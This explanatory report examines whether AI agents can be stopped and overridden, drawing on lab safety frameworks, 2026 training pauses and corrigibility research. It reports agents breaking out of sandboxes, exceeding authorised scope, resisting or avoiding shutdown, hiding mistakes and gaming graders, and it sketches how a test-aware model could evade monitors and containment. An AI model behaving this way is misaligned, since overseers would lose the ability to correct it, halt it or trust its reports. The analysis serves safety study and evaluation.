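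The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI still applies it. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for safeguards, much as ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe.

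Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to the text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison.

### Is control a requirement?

None of the three companies requires controllability in the ISO/IEC sense, which means that a controller can observe the system and give it commands that work.

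| Framework | Is controllability named? | What comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Only implied | Monitoring, restrictions on what models can reach, code review, logs |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Only implied | Safeguards against severe harm, including from models in internal use that are misaligned, meaning that their tendencies differ from what their developers intend |
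| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Its loss is a named risk | Attention to models that interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down |

OpenAI names loss of control as a risk in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. A company can list this risk without ever measuring how long it takes to shut a model down.

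Most of Anthropic's planned measures would help people see what its models are doing. For its internal AI development, it wants an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical activities and AI that searches them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy has much less on whether a command to stop would work. To guard against people misusing their authority, it recommends that developers across the industry who reach the research threshold have controls that even the chief executive cannot easily get around.

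Under the standard for AI agents in Anthropic's usage policy from November 2026, some customers must have a qualified person watch autonomous actions and stop them if necessary, as Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports. The company is also considering an update to its own framework to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

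Developers also try to train models to accept correction. Anthropic's public constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company trains for. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down the model, though Claude may object openly. This training affects whether some controls work, although it does not create a control in ISO/IEC's sense. An instruction to leave a particular server alone works only if the model follows it, whereas an engineer can end a process whatever the model's tendencies are.

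Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is fairly candid about the limits of its outside controls, which include monitoring, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can access) and reviews of code changes. Anthropic claims that these are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about. For misalignment that is both unknown and present in every setting, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", though it also argues that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to exist. The controls are therefore weakest in the case where Anthropic would most need them, and its argument in that case depends heavily on tests of the model's tendencies.

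### A safety case before training continues

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Agents use tools during this process, so they can do harm long before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

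Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, to training, but concedes it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three kinds of safeguard.

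**Alignment training** should give developers reason to believe that the model will not attempt anything harmful. The main danger is a grader that rewards cheating. An airline's agent that earned points for every closed complaint might learn to close complaints without solving them. OpenAI recommends cleaning the training data, checking some of it by hand and adjusting graders to penalise this kind of cheating. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set limits beyond which they do not proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave the plan out.

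Containment tests should show that an attempt to break out would fail. Developers use versions of the model from the training run itself to attack their own sandboxes and the surrounding infrastructure. They also test every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages.

**Monitoring** should show that someone would notice an attempt in time. OpenAI wants live monitors with high recall, meaning they miss few harmful actions, and priority alerts that call a staff member and automatically pause the affected run. This pause is the closest thing in the developers' proposals to controllability as ISO/IEC defines it, because it moves a run into a defined state under a defined condition. Developers should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody, including the agents, can change them.

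A monitor tuned for high recall also flags many harmless actions. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises about 1,100 alerts a day, and only one in eleven is real. If each alert paused the training run, it would stop about every 80 seconds. A developer therefore has to decide which alerts are serious enough for a pause, and some real ones will not trigger one.

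The three safeguards together can look stronger than they are, because their failures may not be independent. Suppose one run in 100 produces a model that tries to escape, containment fails against one attempt in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in 100. If these failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in a million. But a model that recognises tests might behave well during the alignment checks, hold back when developers use it to attack the sandbox and avoid whatever the monitors look for. In the worst case, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 100, so the limit on test recognition matters for all three safeguards.

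The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to internal use and release. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring and allows no live internet access. Once people use the model for practical work, it needs broader access, so its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system become more important. An airline that buys the model receives it after the strictest containment has ended.

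### Pauses and a shelved model

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models headed for deployment, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the company's September post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

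A second pause followed in September, when an agent in training got past a network filter. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, was pausing all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

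Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions. The company's own post of 31 August says the pause applied only to higher-risk training environments. Anthropic also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

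The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

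Authorised scope concerns what a model does with its permissions, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it could do. Suppose the airline's agent is allowed to look up bookings and propose refunds. If it finds a supervisor's password in a log and uses it to approve a refund, it has exceeded its authorised scope, even if the passenger was entitled to the money. An agent could do this without any capability that OpenAI would classify as high or critical, so thresholds alone would not catch it.

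Shelving the model is good evidence that a failed internal test can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of how strict the test was, which depends on the tasks, the pass mark and the failure rate. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and a buyer would want to see both models' results on the same test.

Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly came from a capability threshold. Most of the other decisions followed incidents, so their timing depended on somebody noticing the incident. Anthropic's most recent delay is an exception. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company postponed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. He considers the six-week delay substantial because the leading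 American companies are often only a few months apart.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic was not bound to make these decisions. Its first policy, from 2023, required it to pause development and deployment if it could not establish adequate safeguards before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Such conditions were common at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison, found conditions for halting development in all three policies it covered. Anthropic dropped this commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect.

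Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The remaining commitments depend on Anthropic's rivals and apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the research threshold.

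| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

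The last row describes the situation that Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The pauses of 2026 show that this freedom is real, but outsiders cannot require a company to use it.

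OpenAI has a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one like it.

The argument about competitors has some force, but every leading company can make it about the others, and if they all do, none of them is bound to stop. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the policy change among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with its spending on faster AI research. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions in the other direction, including delaying Anthropic's Mythos model and supporting California's SB 53, as Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts. Those decisions are evidence of the company's intentions, but they don't resolve Calvin's concern about what happens under the policy if those intentions change.

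### Who marks the test

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, need to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic also grades its own progress on safety goals. In October, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards as completed almost three months early. The goal did have an external benchmark, because Anthropic's automated system had to match what participants in its bug bounty programme had found.

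OpenAI's framework gives outsiders even less to check. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that the safeguards sections do not specify a level of assurance, so a commitment to "sufficiently" minimise a risk requires little of the company.

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold in April and again in July 2026, saying that it had proved difficult to put into practice. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports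 that the next day Anthropic stated in its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR's measurements don't settle whether progress has crossed Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the earlier rate. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. Because the threshold lies near the middle of that range, someone has to judge whether it has been met. Until an outsider saw the internal data, only Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, could make that judgement.

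Crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, and it may trigger the commitments about competitors. The policy does not otherwise require Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders look more closely. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its employees. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the internal risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators with less access, such as the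 biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

Access of this kind can correct a company's account of itself, as it did in METR's November review, which began before the embedded programme. However, Anthropic redacted much of METR's accompanying report on the speed of Anthropic's research. McCandlish explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The companies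 also choose their evaluators.

An embedded evaluator can publish a warning but cannot halt a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Mathur reports that regulators could block both releases and internal training. OpenAI has proposed shared checks that every leading developer would have to pass before building more capable models. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI had not proposed a pass mark by 1 December, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

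## The researchers' view: stopping and overriding must be shown separately

Alignment researchers were studying off switches long before AI agents were sold to airlines. Their initial concern was that getting better at a task does not make a system easier to stop and may make it harder. If they are right, even an agent with an excellent record needs separate tests of whether it can be stopped.

### Why a better agent may be harder to stop

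In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It also repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and any new agents it creates are corrigible too. Under ISO/IEC's definition, controllability depends on whether a controller can intervene. Corrigibility also requires the agent to behave in certain ways towards the controller.

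An agent that picks the action with the best expected result will usually get a worse result if someone turns it off, by almost any measure of results, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. According to Soares and colleagues, simple agents are still easy to stop because they cannot resist. The problem appears once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, persuading people not to press the shutdown button, or building a second agent without one.

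Designers could reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues prove that the wrong reward creates new problems. Suppose the airline's agent earns 10 points for finishing its work, and there is a 30% chance that a supervisor stops it first. The agent could lower that chance to 10% by hiding its mistakes, or raise it to 90% by making mistakes on purpose. If nobody stops it, either trick lowers its score by one point. The table gives its expected score.

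| Points for shutting down | Behaves normally | Hides mistakes | Makes mistakes on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent does best by hiding its mistakes, and if it is too large, by provoking the supervisor into shutting it down. The agent does best by behaving normally only when the reward is between these extremes, and the designers would have to find the right range for every situation, including those they had not thought of. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the agent would then gain from finding a way to mislead people that the penalties did not cover.

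*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal and argues that designers can keep such an agent from manipulating people into shutting it down. In laboratory experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms while working on a task, although the results depended on their instructions.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the agent uncertain whether its plan was any good, instead of assigning a value to shutdown. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the person in charge, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it does not know exactly what that is.

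Suppose the airline's agent is considering moving a tour group to another flight. The move has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the airline and a 0.2 probability of being worth -20 because the group misses its cruise. Acting at once is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent asks a supervisor who always judges correctly, only the good moves go ahead, so asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average.

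Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. A robot with this aim loses nothing when she switches it off, because she does so only when the action would have been bad.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor errs with probability $e$, whether the move is good or bad, asking is worth

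$$0.8(1-e)\times 10 - 0.2e\times 20 = 8-12e$$

This is more than 4 only if $e$ is below one third. Asking is worth 5 if the supervisor is wrong a quarter of the time, but only 2 if she is wrong half the time, in which case the agent does better by bypassing her. How often real supervisors err has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the game.

The same calculation shows why a more capable system is not automatically easier to control. Suppose a new model proposes good moves 99% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth $9.9-10.1e$, so asking is better only if the supervisor's error rate $e$ is below about 2%. A supervisor who is wrong in 10% of cases was well worth asking before the upgrade, but the new agent does better without her. An agent would make the same choice if it only believed it was right 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar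 lesson for designers, that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

Bypassing the person is sometimes the right choice. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is more favorable to human judges than assuming a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

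### What the game takes for granted

The result holds only if the machine's goal matches the person's. Suppose training rewarded the airline's agent with 10 points for every completed rebooking, good or bad. The agent would score 10 points by acting at once, but an average of 8 by first asking a supervisor who never errs, because she would block a fifth of its proposed rebookings. It would therefore do best by bypassing her. The game explains why a well-aligned agent would accept control, but it doesn't provide a way to control a badly aligned one.

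Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty about goals is not enough. They describe an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent might investigate which drugs work best, and it would still resist any attempt to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. It can correct its beliefs about the facts, but its programmers cannot correct the mistake they made in telling it what to look for.

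A shared goal is not enough either if the person and the machine know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

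| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$. So the best policy bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, even though both want exactly the same thing.

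The assistant can safely leave every decision to the user if she has all the information it has, or if it can share all of it with her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her only somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, can lead the assistant to consult her less often. An airline that adds two more fields to the supervisor's screen therefore can't assume that an agent that decides when to consult her will do so more often.

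The original game also makes no deduction for the person's attention. With a supervisor who errs 10% of the time, asking about the tour group is worth 6.8, and an agent that makes a deduction for her time will stop asking once the deduction exceeds 2.8. An airline that wants approval for every large refund should therefore enforce it in the payment software instead of relying on the agent to judge that asking is worthwhile.

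### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent that never reasons about its off switch can still learn to avoid it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying earns a larger reward because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The robot learns that it gets more reward by staying inside, although its owners never wanted to discourage it from going out.

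Worse, the airline could accidentally teach its agent to avoid being paused. If supervisors pause the agent whenever it proposes a refund above €500, and the airline keeps training it on the results, it may learn to split large refunds into several small ones.

Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their design, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action, so that the agent does not treat the interruption as part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Q-learning rates an action by the best choice available afterwards, so a forced choice does not distort the rating. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is forced, so it needs a small modification.

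The proofs for these two methods assume that the agent repeatedly explores a small world with a finite number of situations, and that the designers have written a correct reward function. Language-model agents meet neither condition, so a developer that trains them on interrupted work would have to test whether they learn to avoid interruptions.

### Five properties for agents that use tools

Li, Feng and Sun bring the argument up to date for agents built on language models. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, a paper from May, argue that alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability decides whether people can still stop, override, redirect or restrict it when the default goes wrong. They add that a controllable system should remain as useful as before when nobody is giving it such orders. They require five properties:

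- Authority: a higher-ranking order, such as a supervisor's pause, prevails over the user's request and the agent's plan.
- Interruptibility: a stop takes effect in time, and the agent does not continue by another route, such as a different tool or a second agent.
- Runtime enforceability: the system blocks forbidden actions while it is running and does not rely on training alone.
- Persistence: an order stays in force through long tasks and through attempts to make the agent ignore it.
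- Auditability: logs allow people to check afterwards what was ordered and what the agent did.

The engineers' state machine is built on the assumption that states persist. When a supervisor presses pause on the airline's console, the software stays paused until she resumes it. If she only types "no more refunds today" into the agent's instructions, her order is only one of thousands of sentences the model reads, and an insistent passenger may get the model to disregard it an hour later.

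Li and colleagues propose a control layer between the model and its tools. The layer would keep track of orders in force, check each tool call against them, block or pause the agent when necessary, and record the decision. The airline's refund gate does part of this for payments. Li and colleagues present the layer as a design goal and have not built a complete one. They accept that it could block too much harmless work, and that people would have to decide who may override whom.

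### What ControlBench measures

To support their case, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks that each involve something an agent should not do. The tasks fall evenly into six categories: keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with trusted software, running unauthorised commands, extracting confidential instructions, evading rules, and gathering information about internal systems. Language models wrote and filtered the candidate tasks, and people revised and selected the final ones.

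The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can handle files, run commands and browse the web, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It was tested in isolated containers that held fake passwords. The testers compared the plain agent with two versions that had extra safeguards. One used publicly available safety instructions, and the other selected relevant instructions for each session and added new ones based on earlier failures. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the full record of each session and judged whether the agent had done something harmful, even if the session ended with a refusal.

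| Share of tasks failed | Plain agent | With safety instructions | With automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gathering internal information | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The safeguards prevented at most about 45 failures in 900 tasks, and even that gain is uncertain. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the safeguards alone, but their list of settings shows other differences. The plain agent had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the two protected versions had 10 minutes and five retries. The shorter sessions gave the protected versions less opportunity to do harm.

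A more basic question is whether these failures show agents disobeying a stop signal or failing to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues call their measure a failure to yield, and each task is supposed to contain a restriction or stop condition. But this may be implicit, and the testers gave the agent its task at the start and then let it work. The published examples are harmful requests broken into harmless-looking steps, and none shows a person ordering the agent to stop partway. The judge was instructed to assess whether the agent's behaviour was harmful, not how quickly it obeyed an order.

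An agent would do badly on most ControlBench tasks if it did whatever its user asked, however harmful, even if it halted as soon as a supervisor told it to. An agent would do very well if it refused every harmful request, even if it ignored all orders to stop once it had started a legitimate job. An agent that did nothing at all would get a perfect score, because ControlBench includes no ordinary tasks to check that the agent remains useful.

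So ControlBench mainly tests refusal under pressure. This matters for protecting data and surrounding systems, since many of the tasks involve passwords or confidential files. But it does not show how often an agent would keep going after a stop command. A more direct test would give the agent harmless work, order it to stop at a random moment, and count the actions it takes afterwards. The Princeton study of agent reliability did not include such a test either.

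The main experiments also used only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. None of the three versions had a complete control layer, so the results cannot show that the layer Li and colleagues recommend would do better.

They do suggest, more narrowly, that a buyer should not count a written rule as a control until a test has shown that the agent follows it. Both safeguards gave the model more text to read, and the failure rate hardly changed. Li and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged a restriction, added some cautious language and then carried on towards the forbidden goal, though they give no figure for this.

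### Control of what, and by whom?

All these tests check whether a person can control a machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* instead considers whether people can still get what they want. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. People need four things for this: the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of observing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and a system whose parts have goals that fit those of the whole.

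Under this definition, an airline can have a stop button that always works and still lose control. If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to rebook passengers by hand, it can stop the agent during a storm but can't rebook the stranded passengers. Conversely, a small travel agency that can't shut down its supplier's model still has control over what it cares about, selling tickets, if it can switch to another supplier within a day.

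Control also depends on whose goals count. This makes the definition useful for finding out who loses from an AI system, but the definition is hard to turn into a test. A measured loss of control may have nothing to do with AI, since bad weather can also stop an airline from achieving its goals.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat control as a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions. They accept that switching off a model on known hardware is often practical and effective. But this stops only one component, and the harmful process may continue elsewhere. If the airline's agent has sent 300 wrong bookings to a partner airline and the partner's software is now reassigning seats, stopping the agent does not stop the reassignments.

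For an intervention to work, people have to notice the danger and find its source, someone with authority has to act, and it must be possible to isolate the right parts. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the organisation needs an independent fallback, because an organisation that depends on a system may hesitate to switch it off even when the switch works perfectly. A backup helps if it can run without the faulty system, as a separate booking system does for an airline during a shutdown, but a second copy of the faulty agent also has to be stopped.

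Their paper is conceptual and has no data, and its formula for the capacity to intervene lists the factors without showing how to combine them. But several of the factors are easy to check. As a drill, an airline can shut the agent down for an hour on a busy day, then count how many passengers its staff rebooked and how many of the agent's actions continued in other companies' systems.

### Is full control possible?

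Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that any such arrangement can be enough. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control an AI more intelligent than they are. One of his arguments is the paradox that an AI ordered to disobey violates the order whether it obeys or not. He also cites limits on how far anyone can predict, explain or verify such a system's behaviour.

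He also argues that there is a trade-off between control and safety, because the more a system corrects for people's poor orders, the less those orders determine what it does. A self-driving car that takes "stop" literally may halt in the middle of a motorway. A car that works out what its passenger probably needs and drives to a rest area is safer, but it has made part of the decision for her.

The paradox is the easiest to answer. It shows that no system can obey every conceivable order, but a supervisor does not need one that does, and can do a great deal with a few commands that do not contradict themselves, such as "stop" and "pause". The limits on verification are more serious, but the best-known ones in computer science only rule out a method that works for every possible program. They do not prevent engineers from writing and verifying one simple program, such as a refund gate.

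Orseau and Armstrong offer a counterexample to the related claim that a superintelligent agent would necessarily resist shutdown. They prove that even an idealised agent, one that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. But no real computer could run this agent, and the proof assumes a correct reward function.

Other philosophers dispute whether full control should be the goal. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Nyholm argued in 2022 that control over others, unlike self-control, is not always good, so some forms of control over AI might be undesirable. Vacek replied in 2023 that people should have limited but considerable control.

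An airline can accept most of Yampolskiy's argument and still require a working stop command, because its agent is not superintelligent and its payment service runs on separate software. His argument applies more strongly to a system that can rewrite that software or persuade the supervisor not to press the button.

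## Can controllability be tested separately from robustness and security?

An assessor deciding whether to approve the airline's agent could ask for three test reports, on robustness, security and controllability. If good results in two of them guaranteed a good result in the third, the airline would need only two reports.

| | Robustness | Security | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does performance hold when inputs change or parts fail? | Can someone without authority gain access or influence? | Can someone with authority intervene in time? |
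| Assumed cause of trouble | Accidents and ordinary variation | An opponent who looks for weaknesses | Anything, including a change of mind |
| Test | Inject faults, rephrase requests, change data formats | Attack the model, its tools and its accounts | Give each command in each state, under load, and time the effect |
| Pass criterion | Accuracy falls by no more than an agreed amount | No attack in the agreed plan succeeds | Each command takes effect within an agreed time |
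| Typical failure | The agent reads "3/4" as 4 March and refunds the wrong flight | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a passenger's letter | The console shows "paused" while refunds still go out |

How to interpret a failure rate depends on the assumed cause of the failures. A rate measured on accidents predicts very little about attacks, because attackers repeat whatever works. Repeated trials of a stop command give a meaningful rate, because supervisors want the command to work and send it in the ordinary way. But that rate holds only as long as nobody, including the agent, works against the supervisors.

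An agent can pass tests of robustness and security and still fail a test of controllability. Suppose an airline's agent copes with typos and broken tools and resists every attack in the test plan, but a supervisor's stop command halts only the chat. Queued refunds still go out, and the airline loses money the supervisor was trying to save.

Another agent answers correctly and stops within half a second when told to, but it shows a passenger's itinerary to anyone who enters the surname and booking number. A thief can copy both from a discarded boarding pass. Supervisors could stop the agent at any time, but they see no reason to because every conversation looks normal. The agent therefore leaks passengers' data even though it is robust and controllable.

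A third agent keeps thieves out and obeys every command, but it misreads dates. The supervisors stop it after ten wrong refunds in one morning, which limits the damage but leaves the passengers without an agent.

### Where controllability fits in the older vocabulary

Computer scientists settled much of this vocabulary long before language models. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. They divide it into five attributes:

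- Availability: the system is ready to deliver correct service.
- Reliability: it goes on delivering correct service.
- Safety: it has no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment.
- Integrity: nobody and nothing alters it improperly.
- Maintainability: people can modify and repair it.

In this scheme, security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. Robustness is a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to faults that come from outside the system.

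They also describe how a fault leads to a failure. The fault causes an error, which is a wrong part of the system's state, and the error becomes a failure when it reaches the service that users receive. If a programmer confuses two date formats, the mistake in the code is the fault, the wrong flight in the agent's memory is the error, and the wrong refund is the failure. A fault from outside does harm only if the system has a vulnerability to it. For example, an instruction hidden in a passenger's letter is harmless unless the agent treats text in letters as orders.

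Avižienis and colleagues do not include controllability among their attributes of dependability and security. Their nearest concept is a service shutdown, which they define as an intentional halt by an authorised entity, whereas an outage results from a failure. The passenger sees a chat window that doesn't answer in both cases, and also when an attacker has halted the agent. A tester therefore has to show both that the agent stops and that only authorised people can stop it.

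The taxonomy also has a term, "fail-halt", for systems that fail only by halting. Such a system may be quite safe, but the term does not cover whether anyone can halt it while it is working.

Controllability fits the scheme if the stop command counts as a service whose users are the supervisors. This is consistent with TS 8200, which treats the controls as a separate system. The stop command then needs availability, so that it is ready when a supervisor issues it, and reliability, so that it works every time. It also needs integrity, so that nobody can secretly add names to the list of people who may use it.

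Treating the stop as a service gives testers a well-developed set of methods, but it does not require anyone to build the service. If the airline never specified a stop command, the agent can meet its whole specification without one.

Definitions of security also differ in how well they cover breaches by an agent itself. Avižienis and colleagues define security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state. An agent that finds a supervisor's password and approves its own refund has breached security in this sense, even though no outsider was involved. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the EU draft prEN 18282, fits this failure poorly because it deals with malicious third parties.

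The boundary between robustness and security is just as uncertain. CEN's draft quality model defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays correct "under any circumstances", which would include an attack. The agreed test plan should assign the test of the hidden instruction in the letter to one team, or each may leave it to the other.

### When the properties conflict

Avižienis and colleagues warn that some attributes, such as availability and confidentiality, conflict, so designers have to make trade-offs. Control creates several more such conflicts.

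A channel that lets a supervisor override the agent is also a target for attackers. Suppose the airline lets 20 employees override the agent, so somebody is always on duty, and each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least one account is then $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. With two accounts, the chance would be only about 2%, but on some nights neither employee would be at work. Stronger login checks reduce the risk of theft but slow every legitimate override by a few seconds.

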